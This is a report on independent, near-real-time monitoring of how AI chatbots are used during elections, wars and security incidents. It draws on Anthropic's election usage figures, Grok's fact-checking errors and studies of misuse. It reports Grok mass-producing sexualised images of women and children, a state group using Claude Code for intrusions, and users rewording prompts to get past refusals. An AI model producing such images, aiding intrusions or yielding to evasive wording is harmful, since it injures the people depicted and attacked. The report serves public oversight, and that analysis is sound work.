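# Independent real-time monitoring of how frontier AI models are used during crises

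## Who can see how AI models are used

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on computers that their developers own or rent, and the developers keep records, called usage data or telemetry, of what people ask and what the models do in reply. A company can use these records to count how many people asked last week about a polling place, a missile strike or a hacked bank, but hardly anyone else can. Outside monitors, meaning researchers, regulators, election bodies, journalists and civil society groups that do not work for the developer, mostly know what the company has decided to publish, often months later.

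Independent real-time monitoring, or crisis reporting, is a proposal to close that gap when it matters most. During an election, a war or a security incident, developers would publish aggregate figures on a set schedule, and outsiders would have some way to check them. An aggregate figure is a count, share or description that covers many conversations, and nobody should be able to recover a single conversation from it.

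### One question, from the keyboard to the logs

Suppose that a week before an election, a woman in Georgia asks a free chatbot whether she can still vote if her mail ballot never came.

Her browser may send parts of her question directly to advertising and analytics firms, through scripts called trackers that these firms place on web pages. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited the websites of 42 chatbots and found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers. These titles can reveal a lot, because the chatbot typically writes them as summaries of the user's question. Nine sent the user's exact words. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studied nine prominent services and found that several passed on titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that ties the material to a particular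 user. An advertising firm may well know that this woman is worried about her ballot, while her county election office cannot learn how many people share her worry.

When a user's question reaches the developer's servers, the model answers, and the company stores the question and the answer. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, distinguishes the chat log (the text and media on both sides) from its metadata. Metadata can include the time, the model version, the user's device and location, and whether the model refused or the user asked for a new answer.

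Software scans conversations for signs of abuse, and people see them less often. Anthropic says its employees cannot open consumer chats by default, except when users agree to share a chat as feedback or when staff are enforcing its usage policy. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open ChatGPT conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users or fix faults, handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions.

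The company's own researchers come last, and they mostly don't read individual conversations. They have a model sort a large sample and count the results, as Anthropic does with its Clio system. The Georgia question will be counted in a public figure only if someone at the company wants a count of questions about mail ballots and someone agrees to release it.

### What counts as usage data

Usage data show what people typed, but often not why. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email demanding an overdue payment. The email could be a phishing scam or an awkward note to a business associate, and the log would look the same. Crises make users' reasons even harder to infer. If the news reports that a chatbot gives bad advice about a disease, a surge of questions about that disease may come from patients, curious people, or people testing the chatbot.

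People often confuse usage data with other kinds of evidence. In an output audit, outsiders send a model their own questions and record its answers. Red teaming, a structured search for flaws, often works similarly. Such tests can show that a chatbot gets Georgia's ballot rules wrong, but not whether anyone in Georgia asked about them.

Developers also publish reports on misuse they have disrupted, typically case studies of accounts they banned for hacking, fraud or covert propaganda. These reports draw on usage data, but the company chooses the cases and rarely gives a total to compare them with, so readers can't tell whether ten banned accounts represent most of the problem or a small part of it.

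The law also requires some incident reports. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents, and Article 72 covers the monitoring of systems already on the market. An incident report starts from a harm that somebody has noticed, so there might never be one if fifty thousand voters each got a slightly outdated answer.

### What the developer sees in each channel

The Georgia voter used a consumer app, where the developer sees nearly everything. Much of the world's AI use runs through other channels, where the developer's view is less complete. Coverage means which products, customers, countries and languages a set of figures includes, and it is the first thing to check about any published number.

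OpenAI can analyse conversations from paid business accounts, although it does not train its models on them by default. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise account records to workers' roles, the kinds of task they brought, and the finances of the listed companies that employed them. A customer's administrators can manage and delete their organisation's chats, according to a copy of OpenAI's enterprise terms on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

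Other companies build products on a model through its programming interface, or API. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a language app built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo deals with the learner, but the firm hosting the model also receives and processes the text. The host may not know who the learner is or which country they live in, which makes a figure such as "share of US users" hard to calculate for API traffic. By default, OpenAI keeps this traffic for no more than 30 days, except in safety cases, and it keeps none under some customers' contracts. Developers can still count API traffic when they want to. Google's ATLAS study covered 15 million interactions across its Gemini apps and APIs, according to TechFinitive's *Here’s how we’re using AI*.

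The rules on who can see usage have changed most at cloud resellers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their own cloud customers. On Amazon's service, Bedrock, model developers used to see no traffic. In June 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that customers who wanted the new Claude Fable 5 had to let their data leave Amazon's systems. Amazon has since dropped this requirement. AWS's *Data retention* now classes the sharing option as a legacy setting that shares nothing. Amazon keeps Fable prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon keeps nothing. Anthropic's access to Bedrock traffic therefore began and ended, for one model, within about six months, so a record of a developer's coverage will become inaccurate if it is not rechecked.

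Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the 30-day period for the company's strongest models on every platform, because some attacks only show up across hundreds of requests. Banks and other regulated firms objected, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise of September 2026. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan the logs and send any warnings to the customer. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack. Software that scans for cyberattacks could presumably count topics too, but these customers agreed only to the scans for cyberattacks.

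Some governments run models on their own closed networks, including classified ones. The contracts that determine what information developers get back from these networks are mostly not public, and it is prudent to assume that developers receive none.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Stein and colleagues point out that when a business runs one of these models on rented cloud servers, a host still handles the data. There is no such host when someone runs the model on a machine at home. This gap is a problem for crisis reporting because ordinary voters mostly use consumer apps, where the records are good, while a competent propaganda team has a strong reason to run a model where nobody logs its use.

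### Why companies hold the data back and why outsiders want them

Privacy is the most serious reason to keep usage data secret. People ask chatbots about illness and sex and use them as therapists, and employees paste in source code and confidential business plans. Nicholas adds that users who fear exposure may stop asking for help that would have benefited them.

Competition is a weaker reason for withholding aggregate usage figures than for withholding verbatim logs. Researchers at Berkeley built a rival chatbot with about $300 of training by using 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online to train an existing model, which is a fair argument against releasing logs. A competitor could not train a model on the percentage of conversations that concerned elections. But Stein and colleagues concede that aggregate figures can show competitors which industries or regions a company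 has not yet won.

Somebody also has to pay for the analysis, and the same paper warns that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right. Sharing details about misuse is a security concern because they may help future attackers. Usage data may also embarrass a company by showing that people do harmful things with its product, or that the product works less well than advertised. Better statistics won't solve this last problem, because the information that embarrasses the company is often what outsiders are looking for.

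An episode from early 2024 illustrates the case for disclosure. A group named the AI Democracy Projects tested leading chatbots and found wrong registration rules and wrong polling places among the answers. Soon afterwards, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions at all. That was probably a good decision if many voters were getting bad answers, but perhaps not if most were getting decent answers and had nowhere better to turn. The audit had measured the errors, but judging the decision also required knowing how many people asked and what about, which Google did not disclose. Nicholas also worries about harms that nobody thinks to test for. When children ate laundry pods because of TikTok videos, reporters could see the videos. If a chatbot had suggested it in private, poison centres might have been the first to find out.

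Nicholas published these arguments in August 2024, the same month Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public social media posts. Nicholas proposed letting users donate their chat histories to researchers, which raises few privacy problems but produces an unrepresentative sample. The report also called for companies to publish summary statistics, both to answer outside experts' questions and to report patterns found in their own analysis. Finally, it suggested pilots in which researchers would work directly with the logs, either inside a secure environment or by submitting queries for the company to run. Nicholas acknowledged that nobody had tried this last approach on AI conversations and that the privacy protections might not be enough.

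Two months later Stein and colleagues argued that governments should take the lead. They wanted officials to ask for specific data, such as the volume of use by region and industry or the purpose of requests, and link it to incident records to trace harms to the uses that caused them. Their example was Britain's Office for National Statistics, which regularly receives aggregated data from payment companies. They thought voluntary requests would be quicker to arrange, but that most of the data would come from the companies willing to share it, and that governments would need a law to obtain some information.

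*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that developers shared no information about usage trends. Since then, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all published large studies of their own users, and in August 2026 a pilot let outside researchers study a developer's own data. Developers' control over the numbers has changed much less.

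### Independent, real time, crisis

A study's independence depends on who chooses the question, who computes the answer and who decides whether to publish. In most published studies, the AI company does all three.

*Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic and OpenAI, which each analysed about a million conversations, and Microsoft, which analysed about 200,000. All three sorted the conversations with O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and work tasks, which is useful for questions about jobs but no help to an election office. Their results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic built its own hierarchy of tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI used a standard list but reported at different levels of detail. Outsiders can't redo the analyses without the logs. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t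 know how people are really using AI*.

A company can give up only some of this control. For example, it might let election officials write the questions but still run the analysis itself. That would be progress, but writing the questions achieves little if the company can withhold answers it dislikes. The power to block publication probably matters most, because it can undo the benefit of any other concession.

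Outsiders can have full control today if they work with donated conversations, but the coverage is limited. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, pooled 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 users between 2023 and 2025, an average of roughly 160 a week for the whole world, on every subject. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on a much richer set, more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 Americans who volunteered their ChatGPT and Gemini histories for payment. That is still only some fifty people per state on average, too few to show what Georgians asked in a particular week. Donated data can, however, serve as a check on the company's own figures, and Harrington and Vermeulen argue that such checks will remain necessary even where developers do share data.

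The most important measure of real-time monitoring is latency, the time between an event and the publication of figures about it. "Real time" is a loose phrase, and nobody needs these figures by the second. The Enterprise study by Chatterji and colleagues appeared in August 2026 with data through March, a latency of about five months, which is quick for labour economics.

A crisis here means a period when people's questions change fast and a wrong answer can do damage before the usual publication comes out. Elections are easier to prepare for because everyone knows the date and can agree on the questions beforehand, which wars and security incidents seldom allow. For the mail ballot question in Georgia, the figures would have to reach the election office within two or three days, in time for it to correct a web page or brief the people answering its phones.

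## What was published about AI use in the 2024 and 2026 US elections

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people use a chatbot around an election, but none came out within two or three days. It released one set after the 2024 presidential election and two around the midterms of 3 November 2026. Outside researchers also learned something about elections from a dataset Anthropic had built to study work.

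### The 2024 presidential election

Anthropic published *Elections and AI in 2024* on 12 December 2024, five weeks after the US election. The company reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. These figures cover all of Anthropic's products, including the API and access through other companies' platforms. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic counted conversations on those platforms, even though Amazon's cloud service did not show model developers any traffic at the time.

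The same post puts election topics at less than 1% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer app. "Just over 1%" and "less than 1%" can both be true if one is a peak and the other an average over a longer period. Anthropic gave no sample size and no exact dates for either figure, though it dated the clearest rise, in US consumer conversations, to the week of 2–8 November.

In about two-thirds of the election conversations, people asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, including policies, current events and voting patterns. Smaller numbers of people asked for teaching material about democracy or translations of election information. A small proportion broke Anthropic's rules, mostly by asking for campaign material. Over the year the company took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, ranging from warnings to bans for repeat offenders.

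France called a snap election that summer, and Claude's training data, which ended in April, did not include the new dates. Anthropic responded by making Claude's knowledge cutoff clearer to users. Crisis reporting would be especially useful when an election is called at short notice and a chatbot's information about it is out of date. But Anthropic did not publish how many people had asked Claude about the French vote.

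### September 2026

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (14 October 2026) was much more precise. The company used Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio, to analyze 250,000 conversations from one week. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) gives the week as 21–27 September and describes a random sample of US conversations on Claude.ai. The right-hand column below converts Anthropic's percentages into numbers of conversations.

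| What the conversation involved | Share of sample | Roughly how many conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting specifically | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| A request to be told whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% | 25 |
| A request that broke Anthropic's election rules | about 0.002% | 5 |

The broad category includes people following the news, researching policy for school or work, reading up on candidates and working out how to use government services, so a question about renewing a passport might well count as political.

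The two smallest categories contain only a handful of conversations. If the expected count in a sample this size is five, chance could easily produce two or ten. Labeling errors matter even more. If the model that labels the conversations wrongly flagged one in every 10,000, it would add 25 false cases, five times as many as the whole rule-breaking category. According to EconoTimes, the 0.01% for voting advice is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval. If so, the best estimate is lower. It's fair to conclude that both kinds of request were very rare that week, but I wouldn't infer a trend from either number.

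The 0.01% figure is also low because it relies on a strict definition. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. If Johnson had used Claude, his conversation might have been counted as research on candidates, even though he was deciding how to vote.

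### Election Day 2026

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (3 December 2026) reported that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting.

The election share had therefore grown about tenfold since late September, while the broad political share had less than doubled. If every election conversation also counts as political, then politics other than elections made up about 5.2% of conversations in September and a little under 5% on Election Day, so nearly all of the increase in political conversations was about the election itself.

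The 5% probably includes some people who needed no help with voting. Many may have only wanted to know who was winning, since Anthropic had planned for Claude to fetch official tallies on election night. It had also planned to add answers about polling places and identification in late October, using data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information. Such features can attract questions that people would otherwise have put to a search engine. A county election office would want to know immediately if a thousand people couldn't find their polling place, but would have little use for a count of people asking who won the Senate.

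Anthropic found that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood, but that they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in judicial races and ballot measures. Similarly, several voters told NPR they used chatbots for lower-profile races that get little news coverage. Anthropic's finding is perhaps the most useful in its December post because it suggests which contests most need better voter guides, though it would have been more useful before the election.

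The 2024 figure ("just over 1%") and the 2026 figure ("more than 5%") have denominators too different to show that election use grew fivefold. The 2024 figure covers several weeks and all of Anthropic's products, including business traffic that may seldom concern elections. The 2026 figure covers only the US consumer app on a single day, when election use would be expected to peak.

We also can't convert a share of conversations into a number of voters, since one person may open ten chats about the same ballot. Surveys are better for estimating how many people used chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), 8% of US adults used chatbots in connection with the elections, most of them to find out about candidates or issues. That would be roughly 20 million people.

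### What the spring primaries add

Anthropic's Economic Index is a public dataset about how people use Claude. It gives the share of conversations on each of nearly 1,200 topics, by month and by US state. To protect users' identities, it leaves out combinations with too little data. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, used the figures for April and May 2026 to test whether an election makes people ask about politics more.

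Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and eight of them had enough political conversations to appear in the dataset for both April and May. In those eight, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to about 0.5% in May. In 22 states that voted later, the share barely changed. The analysts subtracted the change in the later-voting states from the change in the eight, a method called difference-in-differences, to avoid mistaking the effect of national news for that of a primary. They estimated that the primaries raised the political share by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%.

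With only eight states, the rise could be due to chance, so the analysts tested for this in several ways. Removing the states with June primaries from the comparison group made little difference. Related topics, such as geopolitics, personal finance and news writing, showed no similar rise. The analysts also repeated the calculation for 210 topics, and only two rose more sharply than politics in the states that voted. If primaries had no effect, politics would rank in the top three about one time in seventy.

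The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The data cover only one month before the primaries and one month during them, so nobody can check whether the two groups of states were already diverging. Google searches for "primary election" had already risen in the eight states in April, so April was not a clean baseline, and the analysts reason that their estimate is therefore too low. The three missing states had too little data to include, so the result may not hold where few people use Claude. Monthly totals also can't isolate the last days before a vote or separate questions about polling places from questions about candidates.

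The same analysis found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Nearly half ended in an explanation, and more than a fifth in an analysis or summary. Since political conversations were half a percent of the total, that 3% is 0.015% of all conversations, close to the 0.01% that Anthropic later reported for requests about whom to vote for. The match is mildly reassuring, but both numbers come from Anthropic's own records. The 3% also measures what Claude produced, so it would be low for any chatbot that tends to avoid giving recommendations, however many people asked for them.

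Free Systems also forecast that politics would reach about 0.7% of US conversations in November. It based this on Oregon, which had the highest turnout of the May states, about 37% of adults, and the largest rise in political conversations. Turnout in November is usually similar to Oregon's or a little higher. Anthropic's 10% figure for Election Day does not refute the forecast, because Anthropic defined politics differently.

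### Half a percent or nearly six

Politics made up about 0.5% of US conversations in the Economic Index and 5.75% in Anthropic's October post. Primaries moved the share by only a tenth of a point, so election timing can explain little of the elevenfold gap, but the sources' different definitions of politics can explain much of it.

The Economic Index figure counts conversations that are primarily about politics, while the October figure counts any that touch on it. A student's request for help with an essay on rent control and a shop owner's question about how a new tariff will affect an order both touch on politics, but their main topics may be homework and business operations. The October category also covers more subjects, because it includes public policy and social issues, while the Index has a separate topic for geopolitics.

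A second pair of numbers is easier to confuse because they happen to be nearly the same. The October post gives 0.51% as the share of conversations about elections or voting, while the Index gives half a percent for politics as a main topic.

A company could truthfully use either definition, depending on whether it wanted political use to look trivial or important. The Free Systems author, a former adviser to Facebook, recalls its executives saying that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw in their feeds. Many people replied that a small share of such a large platform could still influence an election. The same argument applies to chatbots, whichever percentage a company chooses.

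### Misuse

Anthropic has reported election misuse in three ways, which makes it hard to say whether the problem grew between 2024 and 2026. For 2024 it reported about 100 enforcement actions worldwide. In October 2026 it reported misuse as 0.002% of US conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, instead presents case studies, with forty pages on influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion by deception. The company warns that these cases aren't typical, and they end in August, before the last two months of the campaign.

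The 0.002% figure is very weak evidence about foreign propaganda. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic had acted against attempts by a foreign-operated network to produce fabricated news. A sample of US conversations would miss such a network unless its members disguised their location, and a sample of the consumer app would miss it if they used the API. Even a perfect count of conversations would measure harm poorly, because one conversation can produce text for thousands of social media posts.

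The December post carries a heading stating that misuse "remained rare". That may well be true of ordinary users.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so OpenAI's figures on election use would matter more than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, contains no usage figures. It describes voting information from Democracy Works, live vote counts from the Associated Press in the US and Brazil, a ban on political advertising, and free security tools for makers of voting systems. OpenAI says that people ask ChatGPT how to register, where to vote and what deadlines apply, but not how many do.

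When NPR asked about voters using chatbots to fill in their ballots, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to that page. Anthropic and Google did not respond, though Anthropic published its September figures nine days later.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* notes that the categories in Google's ATLAS study are too coarse to pick out political uses. ATLAS does show people using Gemini for government tasks such as filing taxes and getting local permits. It is unclear whether Google or OpenAI released election figures elsewhere, or whether Meta or xAI released any for their chatbots.

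Politicians had mostly been worried about deceptive election content. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to recommend measures against it. Companies can respond to such a letter with watermarks and bans, and they can test their own products, as Anthropic (2026) did in April with more than 600 election prompts. None of these steps requires a company to publish usage figures.

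### How long each release took

The table measures latency from the last day of the data to the day of publication.

| Release | Period covered | Published | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on the 2024 election | Peak week, 2–8 November 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 34 days |
| *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* | April–May 2026 | July 2026 or later | At least a month |
| Anthropic, on misuse | December 2025–August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 10 days for the latest possible case, nine months for the earliest |
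| Anthropic, before the midterms | 21–27 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 17 days |
| Anthropic, after the midterms | Election Day, 3 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 30 days |

Anthropic published the figures in 17 days with no outside deadline to meet, which is encouraging. They came out 20 days before the vote, early enough for an election office to act on them, but they covered a quiet week before the election share rose tenfold. The Election Day figures took almost twice as long to publish, too late to help any voter. On the morning of 3 November, the newest usage figures in the table covered a week that had ended 37 days earlier.

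## Choosing what to measure in an election, a war or an incident

Anthropic's figures for Election Day 2026 would have been little use to a county election office even if they had come out that afternoon. They showed that more than 5% of the day's US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, which gives an official no reason to do anything differently.

Suppose that on the day before the vote, a false rumour spreads that a polling place has moved from a high school to a library. The election office can put a notice on its website, call local radio stations, or send someone to the library to redirect people. Whether this is worth doing depends on how many people have heard the rumour and whether chatbots are repeating it. With invented numbers, a useful report might read: "Since noon, users have asked about a moved polling place in this county in 340 conversations, compared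 with 12 in the same hours last Monday. Most of the conversations mention the same high school, and in a fifth of them the chatbot confirmed the move."

The office needs a count rather than a percentage of all conversations to decide how many staff to send. A count of 340 is unusual compared with last Monday's 12. The school's name shows where to send people, and the share of wrong answers is a reason to phone the developer as well as the radio station. The office can't use any of this information after the polls close.

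### Working back from the decision

Someone designing a crisis report can start by asking an official what they might do, what number would change their decision, and how late they could still act. If the official would do the same thing whatever the number was, the developer probably shouldn't publish it, since every extra breakdown costs money and reduces privacy somewhat. It also helps to agree in advance on what counts as a high number, so that people aren't arguing about it the night before an election.

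| Decision | Who takes it | Measure | Breakdown | Latest useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election: correct a rumour about a polling place | County election office | Conversations that mention the rumour, against a week earlier; share in which the model confirmed it | County, polling place, language | A few hours after the surge begins |
| Election: change or block a chatbot's voting answers | Developer, advised by state officials | Wrong answers and refusals | State, type of question, model version | The same day |
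| Election: warn the public about a propaganda network | Election or security agency | Linked accounts removed and what they asked for | Topic, language, suspected country | Before early voting, or within a day once it has begun |
| War: choose which fake video to debunk first | Newsroom or fact-checking group | Claims people ask about most; share that the model wrongly confirmed | Claim, language | A few hours |
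| War: send out advice on shelter or medicine | Aid agency | Questions about each need | Language, large region | One day |
| War: investigate whether a military broke limits on AI use | Legislature or inspector general | Uses by purpose | Command, model | Before the next contract or budget decision |
| Incident: restrict a feature that people are abusing | Developer or regulator | Harmful outputs produced and blocked, per hour | Public account, app, website, API | One day |
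| Incident: search a company's network for intruders | The company's security chief | Confirmed attacks and the general methods used | Industry, method | A few days after detection |

The deadlines in the last column are estimates, and the people listed in the second column should correct them. The regions in the shelter row are large because an army could also use a detailed map of where people are asking for shelter.

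### What to count

Most of these measures start with volume, the number of conversations on a topic. Volume needs a baseline, because a chatbot that gains users will get more questions about everything.

Monitoring should include some topics that nobody chose in advance. In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used its Clio tool to look for risks it had not anticipated (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). Claude picked out conversations about US politics and voting, Clio grouped the similar ones, and Anthropic's safety staff read descriptions of the groups and examined the suspicious ones more closely. This was a kind of crisis monitoring for the company's own use. A version for outsiders would need a fixed list of topics, so that readers can compare one day with the next, and a second list of the topics growing fastest.

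Location is harder to measure. In 2024 Clio did not support analysis by geography, although Anthropic has since published figures by US state. A developer could instead record the county or polling place that a user mentions, without looking at where the user is. But Clio's privacy rules also protect small groups, such as a village of 100 people, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that these rules may hide some discussions of public figures and organisations. The published figures could therefore omit a rumour about one candidate or one small polling place. Exempting a list of official candidates and polling places from these rules might solve much of this problem.

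A count of refusals shows how often a cautious policy leaves people without an answer. It would have shown how often Gemini turned voters away after Google stopped it from answering election questions in 2024. Refusals that include a link to the official election site need a separate count, because they leave the voter much better off. A fall in refusals on dangerous topics could mean that people have stopped asking, or that they have found wording that gets past the model.

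Developers also run classifiers, programs that flag or block conversations that look harmful. Flags are easy to count because the software already produces them, but the count reflects the classifiers' mistakes as well as users' behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers asking about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. If flags for violence doubled in the first week of a war, the cause might be people planning attacks or people asking about the news. To tell these apart, a developer could have staff check a random sample of flags and publish the share that were correct.

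Wrong answers are probably the most valuable thing to count, and the hardest. For polling places, a developer can compare each address the model gave with the official list. In a war, there may be no comparable list on the first day. An easier method combines an output audit with a count from the logs. If outsiders find that a chatbot gets a question wrong 10% of the time, and the developer reports that the question came up in 20,000 conversations, about 2,000 of them probably contained a wrong answer. This works only if the outsiders ask the question roughly as real users do, so the developer should also publish typical phrasings, with personal details removed.

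Coordinated misuse can look harmless when each conversation is read alone. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. A useful report would therefore count networks of coordinated accounts, and the accounts in each, rather than conversations. Anthropic can find such networks partly because it switches off some of Clio's privacy protections for safety work and can trace the results to accounts. Outsiders can't have that access, so they would have to rely on the company's judgement about which accounts belong together.

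### When the output is public

Outsiders have produced several of these measures without a developer's help because Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X.

In June 2025, during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, X users tagged Grok to ask whether claims and videos were real. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), measured how often they did this. The lab used a social media monitoring tool to collect Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June, about 450,000 in all. GPT-4.1 identified nearly 130,000 of them (29%) as being about the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

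The researchers also counted Grok's wrong answers about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. The video got more than 6.8 million views, and users tagged Grok under it 353 times. Grok replied 312 times, sometimes confirming and denying the damage within the same minute. Before X attached a community note, a correction that users write and rate, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note almost as soon as it appeared, and its answers improved, though some were still wrong. This is encouraging for crisis reporting because it suggests that a fact-checker who knows which video people are asking about can improve a chatbot's answers within minutes.

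The study's main weakness is its choice of languages. DFRLab collected posts in English, Arabic and Spanish, but not in Persian or Hebrew, the main languages of the two countries at war. More than 80% of the posts were in English. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how the rest of the world followed the war, but little about what people under bombardment wanted to know. Many of them, if they asked a chatbot at all, may have done so privately. NPR (2025) reported that month that chatbot makers had not shared how often people ask about current events, and X, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not respond to its questions.

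DFRLab published on 24 June, nine days after its data ended. That was faster than any of Anthropic's election releases, but by then the United States had joined the war.

The second case began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs, mostly women but also children. Grok posted the results publicly, thousands of times an hour at the peak, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

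Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and her colleagues at *The New York Times* ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated 65%, or about three million, from a random sample of 20,000. A regulator could have acted on either estimate, although the newspaper counted only images of women, while the Center also counted men and children and included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear.

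The Center's estimate for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age or content would add to the uncertainty. But even 19,000 is terrible and would not have changed what a regulator should do.

The estimates came too late to prompt the first decisions. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had already opened investigations. On 8 January, two weeks before the *Times* article, X had limited image-making on Grok's public account to some paying users, and it tightened the rules again the following week. The number of public images fell sharply, but Conger and colleagues point out that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.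 Some of the abuse may therefore have moved there instead of stopping. Only xAI could have shown how much of it moved, by publishing hourly counts for each product before and after each restriction. Neither xAI nor X responded to the newspaper.

Outsiders can count public output only while they have access to it. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch writes that X blocked the group's work on sexualised images.

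Grok is also unusual in posting its output under its own name. When people copy AI output somewhere else, outsiders find very little of it. In *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025), New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics describes how it and its partners tried to collect every use of AI in political communication around the 2024 US election. They found 71, and three similar databases each had fewer than 100 examples. Research assistants had to scroll through Meta's and Google's advertising archives looking for a small line reading "digitally created", because the downloadable data didn't include it. The researchers are right to reject the conclusion that AI hardly mattered in 2024, because their count reflects how little outsiders could find rather than how much AI was used.

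### When only the developer can see

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company spent ten days investigating while it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it noticed the activity and seven weeks after the ten-day investigation.

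Some delay is reasonable, because an early announcement can alert the attackers and the first theory about who is responsible may be wrong. But a bank that was not among the thirty could have used a short warning in September, even one that listed only the industries at risk and the signs to look for, without naming victims or a country. The authorities may have passed on such a warning privately. A sensible schedule for security incidents would require a brief notice within days and allow the full account to come later.

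The full account also contained an error. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction greatly changes how fast the attack appears to have been, and outsiders had no logs to check either figure against.

Threat reports from AI developers, such as Anthropic's, are a good public source on how people misuse AI, but a poor guide to how often they do. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, and the latest ten months later, in September 2026. The latest covers hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of Claude's abilities into other models. It has enough detail for a security team to learn what an attack looks like. But its finding that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the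 hacking operations applies only to the cases Anthropic chose to describe.

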